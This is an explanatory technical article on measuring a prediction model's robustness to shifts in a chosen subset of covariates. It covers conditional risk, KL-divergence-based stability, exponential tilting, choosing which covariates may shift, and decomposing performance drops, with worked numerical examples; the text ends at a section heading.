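# Measuring how robust a prediction model is to distribution shift in a subset of covariates

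## What is measured, and why test error does not show it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a prediction model and the cases people later apply it to. A hospital may run a model that a vendor developed on other hospitals' patients, or an insurer may use last year's model for this year's customers. Performance often drops after such a shift, and the usual test results don't show this in advance. Robustness to distribution shift is how well performance holds up. A model's overall error is an average over different kinds of cases, and the mix of cases can change, so an analyst can measure robustness in advance, at least for changes in a chosen subset of the input variables.

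A prediction model f takes the covariates X of a case (its input variables: a patient's age, say, or blood pressure) and returns a prediction f(X) of an outcome Y, such as whether the patient has sepsis. A loss function ℓ(f(X), Y) scores the prediction against the true outcome, with higher scores for worse predictions. For yes-or-no outcomes the simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so that the average loss is just the error rate. For a numerical outcome such as a drug dose, analysts often take the squared difference. Test error is the average loss over held-out data: cases that come from the same distribution P as the training data, but that the developers kept out of training. With N such cases,

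test error = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≈ E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where E_P is the expected value under P.

Test error is a valid estimate of performance under P, but P may not be the distribution anyone cares about. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, point out that cross-validation and the bootstrap, the standard ways to get more testing out of a single dataset, also assume that training and test data share a distribution. Using them gives a more precise estimate of performance under P.

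### Two kinds of shift

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Two different things could explain the nine-point drop. Maryland may have more people of the kind whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia. Or people with the same demographics may have different chances of holding a job in the two states, in which case the pattern in the West Virginia data doesn't hold in Maryland.

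Covariate shift is a change in the mix of people that leaves the distribution of Y given X unchanged. A change in how Y depends on X is called conditional shift or outcome shift, among other names. The appropriate repair depends on the kind of shift. If Maryland only has more of the hard cases, the analyst can reweight the West Virginia records to resemble Maryland and refit the model. If outcomes depend on the covariates differently in Maryland, the analyst may have to collect new data there or look for further covariates that make the relationship the same in both states.

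Covariate shift can have ordinary causes. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) gives the example of patient populations and measurement practices that vary between hospitals. Conditional shift can come from a change in measurement error, in people's behaviour, or in the distribution of an unrecorded factor. Real shifts usually contain some of both, and *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the resulting change in average loss into two parts. The covariate part is the change in average loss when the new covariate distribution replaces the old one but outcomes depend on covariates as before. The outcome part is the further change when the new dependence of outcomes on covariates is also introduced.

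In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in 172 pairs of distributions from 8 tabular datasets and found that changes in Y given X were the most common kind. These datasets are not a random sample of prediction problems. Still, a measure that deals only with covariate shift, a change in the mix of cases, covers one way for a model to fail, and this evidence suggests it may be the less common one.

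### Conditional risk

Let Z be the shifting covariates, the subset of X whose distribution the analyst allows to change. The conditional risk is the model's expected loss among cases that share the same value of Z:

R(z) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y) | Z = z].

If Z is age and the loss is 0-1, then R(70) is the error rate among seventy-year-olds, averaged over everything else that varies among them. Test error is what one gets by averaging R over the ages in today's data, each weighted by how common it is. In symbols, test error estimates E_P[R(Z)]. (This is the law of total expectation: average within each group, then across groups.)

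Now let the distribution of Z change from P to some other distribution Q. Writing q(z) for the new share of cases with Z = z, the new average loss is

E_Q[ℓ] = Σ q(z) · E_Q[ℓ | Z = z] = Σ q(z) · R(z) = E_Q[R(Z)].

The argument depends on the middle step, which replaces the loss that seventy-year-olds will incur in the new population with the loss they incur now. This replacement is valid if the distribution of (X, Y) given Z stays the same, which Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) assume in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*.

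When Z is only part of X, the condition is stronger than the usual covariate shift assumption that the distribution of Y given X stays the same. Suppose Z is age alone, and the new hospital's seventy-year-olds are sicker than the old hospital's. Even if the relation between the full set of covariates and the outcome were identical in both places, R(70) would still differ, because it would average over a different mix of patients. The condition reduces to the usual assumption only when Z includes every covariate.

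A table with invented numbers shows what test error leaves out. Models A and B have the same error rate on today's population, in which a tenth of people are 65 or over. In the older population, half are 65 or over, and the two younger groups are smaller but keep the same ratio to each other.

| Age group | Share today | Share in older population | R(Z), model A | R(Z), model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
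| Under 40 | 50% | 27.8% | 9% | 5% |
| 40 to 64 | 40% | 22.2% | 10% | 10% |
| 65 and over | 10% | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| **Average loss today** | | | **10%** | **10%** |
| **Average loss, older population** | | | **12.2%** | **21.1%** |

The two models have the same average error in today's population, so an analyst who looks only at the average cannot tell them apart, however much held-out data from that population is available. Model B's low error among younger people offsets its high error among older people, but only while younger people make up a large enough share of the population. A shift toward younger people would favor model B. If everyone aged 65 or over left the population, its error would fall to 7.2%, while model A's would fall only to 9.4%. The table shows how exposed each model is to a change in age mix. Whether that exposure matters depends on which way the mix is likely to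 move, and a cautious analyst who does not know will look at the direction that increases error.

Namkoong and colleagues give a similar example from real data. They consider an analyst in 2015 who trains two models on a national health survey, one with gradient-boosted trees and one with a random forest (both build their predictions from many decision trees). The two models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out 2015 data, but their accuracy diverged sharply in the following years.

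Groups are harder to choose than the table suggests. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) examine a model that predicts the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin, and calculate its conditional risk by age, by race, and by both together. Performance varies considerably across the combined groups, in a way that looking at age and race separately does not show. Z will therefore often need several variables, which makes conditional risk harder to estimate because the analyst sees only one loss for each patient, not the average loss among all patients with the same Z. The analyst can average the losses within each of three age groups, but with a dozen covariates hardly any two patients match. The usual solution is an auxiliary model that predicts the first model's loss from Z.

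### When the new distribution is known

If the new distribution is known, estimating the model's error under it is an old and fairly tractable problem. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, prove that ordinary cross-validation is no longer guaranteed to be (almost) unbiased under covariate shift, and that a simple weighting restores the guarantee. The method multiplies each case's loss by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of its density under the new distribution Q to its density under the old distribution P. Averaging under P means multiplying by p(x) and summing, so p(x) cancels, leaving the average under Q.

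They also show how badly the unweighted version can mislead, using a toy regression problem with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2. They chose a tuning parameter with each method and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The mean error on the shifted test data was 0.356 when they used ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 when they used the weighted version. The best available choice would have given 0.069.

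Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study the case where the evaluator has covariates but no outcomes from the new setting, and past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded in the old one. Their target is again a conditional expected loss averaged over the new covariate distribution. They note that the evaluator cannot use the available data to test the assumption that Y given X is the same in both settings. That assumption has to be based on knowledge of the subject.

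### Measuring the size of a shift

Often nobody knows Q. Then it makes no sense to ask for the error under Q, but one can still ask how far the distribution would have to move to do serious damage, and for that one needs a scale. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution Q and the present one P it is

D(Q‖P) = Σ q(z) · log( q(z)/p(z) ),

the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much more common each value has become. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The logarithms here are natural ones.

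Changing a coin's chance of heads from 10% to 50% gives a divergence of 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9), or 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51. The shift to an older population in the table has the same divergence, because the younger groups all shrink by the same factor and only the split between people over and under 65 changes. Smaller shifts have much smaller divergences, and raising the chance of heads from 10% to 20% gives only 0.04. *TAFFY* (2026), which introduces a prediction model for tabular data, treats a divergence of 0.1 as a mild shift and notes that it moves a 50/50 split to about 72/28.

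KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Changing a coin's probability of heads from 50% to 10% gives a divergence of 0.37, which is smaller than the divergence for a change from 10% to 50%. In the measures of robustness, the new distribution always comes first.

The divergence is infinite if Q gives any weight to a value of Z that never occurs under P. If the present population has no patients over 90, every population that contains some is infinitely far away, whether it has one such patient or a thousand. Any method that works from present data faces a limit of this sort, since those data contain no losses for such patients. Reweighting can make rare cases common, but it cannot supply the missing losses. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model with data from an emergency department only. One cannot reliably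 estimate how it would do in an intensive care unit, where things happen that cannot happen in an emergency department.

### The task, and the alternative to it

The task is to measure how much shift in Z a trained model can tolerate, using only held-out data from the present distribution. One approach is to fix an unacceptable level of average loss and find the smallest shift that reaches it. Another is to fix a subpopulation size and find the highest average loss in any subpopulation at least that large.

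An alternative is to test the model in a new setting, such as another hospital, which medical statisticians call external validation. Where this is possible, it has the large advantage of exposing the model to every kind of change the new setting brings, including changes in how outcomes depend on covariates, which a calculation about Z does not account for. But researchers seldom do it. Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025), in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, followed up a random sample of 109 articles, published between 1995 and 2020, that each developed a clinical prediction model. They found later external validation for 18 of the models (17%). In 17 cases, the developers reported that clinicians had used their model in practice, but only 4 of those 17 models had a later external validation.

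Prediction models in intensive care have a similar record. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict when a patient will deteriorate, of which 84 (14.7%) included a test at a new hospital. The AUROC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking of patients by risk, was 0.037 lower there on average, and more than 0.05 lower in about half the studies. Seventy of the 84 studies used one or both of the same two American databases, so even the external tests mostly involved familiar data.

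Sometimes no outside data are available to test a model. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that a lender cannot ethically gather new loan data by forcing customers to change their spending. Even when a second dataset exists, it may be of limited use. If a model developed at one hospital performs well at a second, but the analyst cannot say how the two differ, that result is weak evidence of how it will perform at a third.

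Using only present data, the analyst first decides which covariates belong in Z and what to hold fixed, then chooses a measure of robustness. To estimate that measure, the analyst fits an auxiliary model for the conditional risk, corrects for that model's errors, and computes an error bar. The analyst can safely compare prediction models only after these steps and, where later or outside data exist, can then check whether the ranking held up.

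## Choosing which covariates may shift and what is held fixed

The choice of which covariates Z may shift also determines what is held fixed. If an analyst lets only the age mix change, they assume that the distribution of everything else among people of a given age stays as it is in today's data.

### What the assumption requires

Write W for the covariates outside Z, so that X = (Z, W). The distribution of everything other than Z has two factors:

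P(W, Y | Z) = P(W | Z) · P(Y | Z, W).

The usual covariate shift assumption fixes only P(Y | Z, W). When only Z may shift, the distribution of the other covariates given Z, P(W | Z), must also stay the same. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, get the same condition by treating Z as the only covariate and W as part of the outcome.

The assumption holds when selection into the data depends only on Z. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built such a case from Californian census records, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They drew 80% of the training data, but only 20% of the test data, from people of about 25 and under. Because they selected people by age group alone, any differences between thirty-year-olds in the two datasets are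 due to chance.

The analyst's calculation fails when two places differ in more than their age mix. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, as Cai and colleagues note. In an invented example, a model's error rate among forty-year-olds is 10% for graduates and 30% for everyone else, in both states. If 40% of forty-year-olds are graduates in Maryland and 20% in West Virginia, then the overall error rate at that age, R(40), is 22% in Maryland and 26% in West Virginia. The error differs even if the two states have the same age mix and the outcome depends on the covariates in the same way in both. With Z = age, the calculation would miss this difference, but adding education to Z would account for it.

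If the whole conditional distribution P(W, Y | Z) is unchanged, then R(z) is unchanged for every model and every loss function, which is what an analyst comparing models needs. The calculation itself requires only that R(z) stay the same. That could happen even if P(W, Y | Z) changed, provided the effects on R(z) cancelled, but they might cancel for one model and not for another.

### Adding variables to Z can only lower stability

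Putting more variables in Z weakens the assumption about what stays fixed, but it may also lower the stability, which is the smallest KL divergence by which the distribution of Z must change for the average loss to reach the threshold y. It cannot raise the stability, because a larger Z allows every shift that a smaller Z allows, along with others. For example, if smoking is added to a Z that contained only age, any change in the age mix is still allowed, as a change in the joint mix of age and smoking that leaves smoking at each age as it was. This change has the same divergence and the same average loss under either choice of Z.

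Jensen's inequality gives a short proof. It starts from a classical formula of Donsker and Varadhan, which Namkoong and colleagues use to compute stability:

I(Z) = max over λ of { λy − log E_P[exp(λR(Z))] }.

Let Z′ consist of Z and some further variables.

1. Averaging the finer conditional risk within each value of Z gives back the coarser one: R(Z) = E_P[R(Z′) | Z].
2. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is no more than the average of its values: exp(λR(Z)) ≤ E_P[exp(λR(Z′)) | Z].
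3. Averaging both sides over Z gives E_P[exp(λR(Z))] ≤ E_P[exp(λR(Z′))].
4. Taking logarithms and subtracting from λy reverses the inequality, so for every λ the expression in braces is at least as large for Z as for Z′. The same is then true of the maximum, and I(Z) ≥ I(Z′).

The two are equal if the added variables make no difference to the model's error once Z is known. The largest choice of Z is (X, Y). A case's covariates and outcome together determine its loss, so R(Z) is the loss itself, and the result is the joint stability, which is the lowest value that any choice of Z can give.

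The differences can be large. In another invented example, half the population is young, half is old, and half of each age group smokes. A classifier's error rate is 5% for young non-smokers, 15% for young smokers, 10% for old non-smokers and 30% for old smokers, so its overall error rate is 15%.

| Variables in Z | Values of R(Z) | Stability, threshold 18% | Stability, threshold 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
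| Age | 10%, 20% | 0.193 | infinite |
| Age and smoking | 5%, 15%, 10%, 30% | 0.049 | 0.52 |
| All variables and the outcome | 0%, 100% | 0.003 | 0.034 |

The infinite value shows that a Z with too few covariates can miss the shift that matters. No age mix can push the error above 20%, so with Z = age the model looks safe at a threshold of 25%. But older smokers, who make up a quarter of the population, have an error rate of 30%, and a clinic that treats mostly older smokers would have an error rate near that.

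The bottom row is pessimistic for a different reason. When the outcome itself may shift, the smallest shift that raises the error rate simply makes the model's mistakes more common, regardless of whom they affect. Raising the error rate from 15% to 18% takes only a tiny divergence, because whether the model errs is a single yes-or-no quantity. Under 0-1 loss, joint stability depends only on the test error and the threshold, so it cannot help an analyst choose between two classifiers with the same test error.

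Duchi and colleagues show the same problem with numerical outcomes. In their simulation, 85% of the points lie to the right of zero and have noisy outcomes, while the other 15% lie to the left and have no noise. The straight line with the lowest average loss has a mean absolute error of 1 on the left and about 0.8 on the right. When only X may shift, the worst case consists of the left group, which the model fits worse. When X and Y may both shift, it consists mostly of points on the right whose outcomes happen to be far from the line.

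The choice matters outside prediction too. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, ask how far a distribution must move before an estimated quantity, such as the slope of a fitted line, falls to zero. They try this on Anscombe's quartet, four small artificial datasets with nearly the same fitted line and the same p-value. In one of them a divergence of 0.77 brings the slope to zero if the whole distribution may change, but no change in the distribution of X alone ever does. In another, where the points follow a curve, a divergence of 0.46 is enough in either case. (They report the exponential of minus the divergence, so their scale runs from 0 for stable to 1 for unstable.)

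### Letting some variables change given others

A practice can change while the population stays the same. Subbaswamy and colleagues consider a diagnostic model that relies on a laboratory test, and ask how well it would perform in a hospital whose doctors order that test more or less often. Letting the whole covariate distribution shift is a poor way to find out. When they did this with a real model and took the worst 60% of the data, the age distribution was very different from the original, so the result mixed a change in medical practice with a change in who the patients were.

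Their solution is to sort the variables into three groups. Some keep their distribution (call these H), some may change given H (these are Z), and the remaining variables V follow from the other two as before. The data distribution then factors as

P(H) · P(Z | H) · P(V | Z, H),

and the analyst replaces only the middle factor, with some new Q(Z | H). (Subbaswamy and colleagues use the letters differently, with Z for the variables that keep their distribution and W for those that change.) The conditional risk now depends on both groups, and the new average loss is the average of R(Z, H) with H drawn from today's distribution and Z from Q(Z | H). If H is empty, this is the ordinary scheme again.

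The fixed set H can include the outcome. In the sepsis model, H contains demographics and disease status, and the shifting set Z contains the decision to order the test. Any subpopulation the method selects must have the same mix of ages and the same proportion of sepsis patients as the full data, and can differ only in who was tested.

The result alone does not predict what would happen if a hospital adopted a new rule for ordering tests. Suppose doctors order the test mainly for patients with a fever, and fever is not in H. Giving more weight to the tested patients in the old data then also makes fever more common in the weighted data. But requiring the test for every patient would not make fever more common, so the weighted data would not represent the hospital's patients under that rule.

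According to Subbaswamy and colleagues, the causal reading is valid when, informally, H contains enough variables to account for whatever influences both the decision to test and the things that the decision affects. In the simplest case, a single variable changes, there are no unrecorded common causes, and H contains every variable that the changing one does not affect. The shift is then equivalent to replacing doctors' rule for ordering the test. With unrecorded common causes, the causal reading may still be possible, but H must include a particular set of variables that the analyst identifies from a causal diagram.

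Disease status belongs in H if ordering the test does not change it. But if a hospital records sepsis only in patients who had the test, ordering more tests changes the recorded disease status, and holding it fixed no longer makes sense. An analyst cannot tell from the data alone which case applies. An analyst who cannot defend the causal interpretation can still use the measure to describe how badly the model does among patients like these when doctors order tests in this pattern.

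### Values that the data do not contain

Stability measures robustness only to reweightings of the cases in the data. A model with high stability can still fail completely on kinds of cases that are not in the data.

Cai and colleagues trained two models to predict employment, each on a sample with too many young people, and tested both on the general population. One sample overrepresented people aged 25 or under but included older people too. Reweighting it to resemble the general population and refitting the model raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The other sample contained nobody over 25, so reweighting could not make it representative. They instead added data on people of all ages, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

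Namkoong and colleagues argue that this limit matters little in practice, because they work with the distribution of a performance measure, which is often natural to model with a long, continuous tail. This is reasonable for a quantity like the total cost of running a queue, but less reassuring for a prediction model. The observed conditional risks may well cover the whole range from 0 to 1, but we cannot infer from them the risk for a type of patient who is absent from the data.

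A larger Z makes the problem worse. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 held-out cases average about ten per combination, and many combinations will have none. An auxiliary model will still return a number for an empty combination, but only by extrapolating from other cases. The finer scheme of Subbaswamy and colleagues requires the variation to exist within each value of H. If doctors tested every sepsis patient over 80, the data cannot show how the model performs on such patients when they are untested, even if many younger patients went untested.

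### How often the fixed part moves

Liu and colleagues found that changes in Y given X were the most common kind of shift in tabular data. They also measured how much of the loss in accuracy these changes explain, using 169 pairs of datasets, such as census records from two states, in which a model trained on one lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy on the other. Changes in Y given X accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs (the paper's introduction gives 80%), and for over 60% of the loss in 70.2% of the pairs.

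The table lists the cases that Liu and colleagues examined most closely. For each case, they also trained 22 types of model, with 200 settings each, and measured how well accuracy on the original data predicted accuracy on the new data. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Data and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of loss from changes in Y given X | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
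| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, young to old (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

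These results are a bigger concern for a small Z than for a large one, because a small Z also requires P(W | Z) to stay the same, and a study of changes in Y given X does not count violations of that requirement. However, the headline percentages cover only pairs with a large loss of accuracy, so they do not show how often Y given X changes when a model is moved to a new place. Most of the shifts are between places, and the only natural shift in the table that consists mainly of a change in covariates is over time. That offers some support for using these measures to ask how a model will do in later years at the same site, but it comes from a single dataset.

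Liu and colleagues suspect that changes in Y given X usually come from missing variables. When they added how well a person speaks English to the income model for California and Puerto Rico, the loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of what had looked like a change in Y given X was a shift in this missing covariate. Duchi and colleagues similarly argue that if data for predicting reoffending omit income and location, the chance of reoffending for a given type of crime is likely to differ between racial groups. They are less worried about tasks where human annotators work out the label from the input itself, as they do for many images and texts.

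### Splitting a drop in performance once new data exist

After deployment, an analyst who has some labelled cases from the new setting can check how far the assumption held. The difficulty is that the two conditional risks, R_P in the old setting and R_Q in the new one, can be compared only at values of Z that occur in both. Cai and colleagues therefore introduce a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to values that are common in both datasets:

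s(z) ∝ p(z)q(z) / (p(z) + q(z)).

They then go from the old average loss to the new one in three steps:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

In the first bracket, the mix of cases moves from P to S while the conditional risk stays at its old values. In the second, the mix stays at S and the conditional risk changes. In the third, the mix moves from S to Q under the new conditional risk. The second bracket measures how much a change in (X, Y) given Z raises the risk, and a stability calculation assumes that this change does not occur.

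Suppose young cases make up 80% of the old data and 20% of the new, and the error rate rises from 10% to 12% for young cases and from 20% to 30% for older ones. The shared distribution is half young and half older. Moving from the old mix to the shared one raises the average error from 12% to 15%, changing the conditional risk raises it to 21%, and moving to the new mix raises it to 26.4%. The change in conditional risk therefore accounts for 6 of the 14.4 points. The simpler two-part split, which *Who experiences large model decay and why?* takes as its starting point, moves the mix all the way to the new distribution before changing the conditional risk, and it attributes 8.4 points to that change. Both answers are valid, but they compare the old and new error rates in different populations, so a report should state which split it used.

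To estimate the three terms, the analyst trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones using Z. If there are equal numbers of each, an old case is weighted in proportion to the classifier's probability that it is new, and a new case in proportion to the probability that it is old. Cases that are hard to classify therefore count most. Unequal numbers require a simple correction. The method needs enough labelled new cases to evaluate a model, but fewer than training one would require. Cai and colleagues also derived confidence intervals and found that other reasonable definitions of S led to much the same conclusions.

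For an employment model trained on West Virginia data without information on people's education, the split attributed a substantial part of the performance drop in Maryland to a change in Y given X. Adding education and retraining, still on West Virginia data only, raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

Later methods break the parts down further. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) does this with confidence intervals and without a detailed causal diagram, though it assumes that the old and new covariate distributions overlap. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* looks for subgroups with a large drop, because a small average change can hide a serious one for some people. The analyst sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum drop worth finding, and the method then searches for a set of variables whose shift explains the drop.

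### How to choose Z, and how a bad choice shows

The choice has to begin with knowledge of the setting. If a hospital expects older patients because a care home is opening nearby, age belongs in Z. So does frailty, since care-home residents are probably frailer than other people of their age. Blood pressure can stay out if its distribution given age and frailty is likely to stay the same. Any other variable should be added to Z if its distribution given Z would still change and the model's error depends on it.

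Z may contain variables that the prediction model does not use. Li and colleagues mention prompt length and other information about the input, as well as demographic attributes such as race and income. A variable such as language or hospital site can therefore be worth recording just for the evaluation.

When nobody knows what will change, Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest computing their measure for one variable at a time to find which ones a result is sensitive to. An analyst can do the same with stability, then add variables to Z one by one. If stability falls sharply when a variable is added, the model's error varies a lot with that variable, and the analyst should find out whether it is likely to shift. The nesting result implies that true stability cannot rise as variables are added. If the estimate rises by more than its error bar allows, the auxiliary model is probably the cause.

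If Z contains too few covariates, the model's error will differ between settings among cases with the same Z. An analyst with data from several sites or years can check for this before deployment by treating one site as old and another as new and applying the split of Cai and colleagues. A large middle term means that Z leaves out something important or that the outcome depends differently on the covariates at the two sites. Even without outcome data, the analyst can reweight one site's cases to match the other's distribution of Z and then compare the remaining covariates, W. If their distributions still differ, P(W | Z) is not the same at the two sites.

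The population produced by the smallest damaging shift can show whether Z is too large. In the example with age and smoking, at a threshold of 18%, the share of older smokers rises from 25% to 38%, and a clinic manager could judge whether that is likely. If the shift instead favours scattered cases that no real change would make more common together, the stability is low for a reason that has little to do with deployment. Even a carefully chosen Z can have this problem. Namkoong and colleagues limited Z to a short list of the 396 covariates in their health survey, but their measure still rated one model as clearly more stable than another that did about equally well in later years. They conclude that even the short list may have made the measure too conservative for comparing models that perform so similarly.

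## Stability: the smallest shift that pushes error past a limit

Suppose a hospital would stop using a model if its error rate reached 30%. Stability is the size of the smallest change in the patient mix that would take the error rate that far. For a threshold y, Namkoong and colleagues define it as

I_y = inf { D(Q‖P) : E_Q[R(Z)] ≥ y },

where Q can be any distribution of the shifting covariates Z. (The infimum, "inf", is the minimum, or the limit that the divergences approach if no single Q attains it.) Every Q that meets the condition is a population in which the model does unacceptably badly, and I_y is the divergence of the nearest one. In any population closer than that, the average loss stays below y, provided that the distribution of everything else given Z has not changed.

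### From a whole distribution to one number

If Z has a thousand possible values, Q consists of a thousand shares. The analyst doesn't have to search every possible Q, because the nearest population whose error exceeds the limit always belongs to a one-parameter family.

To see why, imagine moving a sliver of weight in Q from the value a to the value b. Per unit of weight, the average loss rises by R(b) − R(a), and the divergence changes by log(q(b)/p(b)) − log(q(a)/p(a)). At the nearest bad population, every such exchange must have the same price in divergence per unit of loss. Otherwise one could make the cheap exchange, undo the expensive one, and end up with the same loss at a smaller divergence. If λ is this common price, then log(q(z)/p(z)) must equal λR(z) plus a constant, or

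q_λ(z) = p(z) · exp(λR(z)) / M(λ), where M(λ) = E_P[exp(λR(Z))].

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. It gives more weight to cases with higher conditional risk, and equal weight to cases with the same conditional risk, even if they differ in other ways.

A short proof shows that no distribution outside the family does better. Splitting log(q/p) into log(q/q_λ) + log(q_λ/p) and averaging over Q gives

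D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖Q_λ) + λE_Q[R(Z)] − log M(λ).

1. The divergence D(Q‖Q_λ) is never negative, and an unacceptable Q has E_Q[R(Z)] ≥ y. So for any λ ≥ 0, D(Q‖P) ≥ λy − log M(λ).
2. Since this holds for every such λ, D(Q‖P) is at least as large as the maximum of the right-hand side.
3. Let λ* be the value at which the tilted population has an average loss of exactly y. For Q = Q_λ*, both inequalities behind step 1 become equalities, so this population attains the bound.

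The result is the formula used earlier to show that adding variables to Z cannot raise stability:

I_y = max over λ of { λy − log E_P[exp(λR(Z))] }.

Finding λ* is easy because the average loss in the tilted population rises with λ. A computer tries a value of λ, raises it if the average loss is below the threshold y, lowers it if the loss is above y, and repeats. The value λ* is also the slope of the stability curve, the rate at which stability grows as y increases.

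### An example with two groups

Model C has an error rate of 50% in a group that makes up 10% of the population, and 10% among everyone else, so its test error is 14%. For the error rate to reach 30%, halfway between the two groups' rates, the first group must grow to half the population. The stability is therefore the divergence of a change in that group's share from 10% to 50%, which is 0.51.

The tilt gives the same answer. The odds of belonging to the bad group must rise from 1/9 to 1, a factor of nine, and the groups' risks differ by 0.4. So exp(0.4λ*) = 9, which makes λ* about 5.5. Putting that into the formula gives 5.5 · 0.3 − log 3.12, or 0.51.

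| Threshold | Share of the bad group needed | Stability | Small-degradation formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12.5% | 0.0032 | 0.0035 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.092 | 0.125 |
| 25% | 37.5% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 40% | 75% | 1.19 | 2.35 |
| 50% | 100% | 2.30 | 4.50 |
| Above 50% | impossible | infinite | finite |

### Small degradations

The last column comes from an approximation that works when y is only a little above the present average loss m = E_P[R(Z)]. For small λ, log M(λ) is close to λm + λ²Var R(Z)/2. The expression to maximize is then λ(y − m) − λ²Var R(Z)/2, which peaks at λ = (y − m)/Var R(Z) and gives

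I_y ≈ (y − m)² / (2 Var R(Z)).

If the conditional risk is normally distributed, the formula is exact at every threshold, and the worst shift moves the distribution until its mean is y, without changing its shape. An error rate can't be exactly normally distributed, because it lies between 0 and 1.

So if two models have the same test error, the one whose error varies less with Z is more stable, at least for small degradations. The formula can be inaccurate for larger ones. At a threshold of 30%, it overstates the stability of model C by about three quarters, because the errors are concentrated in a small group and the variance doesn't capture how much the overall error can rise as that group grows. When most people have a high risk and a small group has a low one, the formula understates stability. The exact calculation takes a fraction of a second, so the formula is more useful for understanding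 stability than for computing it.

### When stability is zero or infinite

Stability is zero if the model's average loss is already at or above y, since no shift is needed. It can also be zero when the loss is unbounded, as squared error can be. If very large conditional risks, though rare, are frequent enough that E_P[exp(λR(Z))] is infinite for every positive λ, then a tiny increase in the weight on those cases can raise the average loss past any limit. This can't happen with an error rate, which is bounded.

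Stability is infinite if y is above the highest conditional risk, because an average cannot exceed its largest component. If y equals that highest risk, the population must shift to consist entirely of the worst group, and the stability is minus the logarithm of that group's current share. For model C this is −log 0.1, or 2.30.

Stability can be infinite merely because Z leaves out a covariate that matters, as the example with age and smoking showed. It is also infinite, at every threshold above the test error, if the held-out patients are all alike. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) discusses this problem for experiments on treatments. Earlier studies had found that results looked less robust when the treatment's effect varied more within the sample. Recruiting similar participants can thus make results look more robust, but a uniform sample represents fewer populations, and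 its apparent robustness carries over only if the effect also varies little in the population of interest. An analyst who finds a very high stability should therefore check how varied the held-out cases are.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold is in the same units as the loss, so it can be based on the decision the model supports. If doctors working without the model would misclassify 25% of patients, a model with a higher error rate does harm, so 25% is a natural limit. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (Spini, 2021) applies the same measure to the average effect of a policy and suggests a threshold that reflects the policy's cost or the value of its best alternative.

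All the models in a comparison need the same threshold, because setting each one's limit at, say, twice its own test error would allow the worst model the most errors. Namkoong and colleagues based the common threshold on the model with the best average performance, which gives that model an advantage. For the health survey, they used about three times the lowest test error. They also compared three rules for deciding which job a busy server handles next. For that comparison, they replaced the conditional risk with the total cost of a simulated run and set the threshold at 3,721, twice the lowest average cost among the rules.

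| Rule | Average cost | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on the simulator | 1,862 | 0.157 |
| Index based on delay cost and service speed | 1,929 | 0.212 |
| First come, first served | 2,346 | 0.039 |

The index rule was the most stable, though its average cost was slightly higher than the neural network's. It also held up better in simulations of five specific changes, such as a sudden rise in arrivals or a gradual slowdown in service.

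Which of two models is more stable can depend on the threshold. For example, a model D with no errors in half the population and a 28% error rate in the other half has the same 14% test error as model C. At a threshold of 15%, D is less stable than C (0.0026 against 0.0032), but at 25% it is more stable (0.35 against 0.27), and at 30% its stability is infinite. Stability reflects how widely the risk varies when the threshold is low and how bad the worst groups are when it is high. Namkoong and colleagues recommend plotting stability over a range of thresholds, even when the analyst has an exact limit in mind. At very high thresholds, the estimate is less reliable because it depends on a few extreme cases.

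### Reading the number

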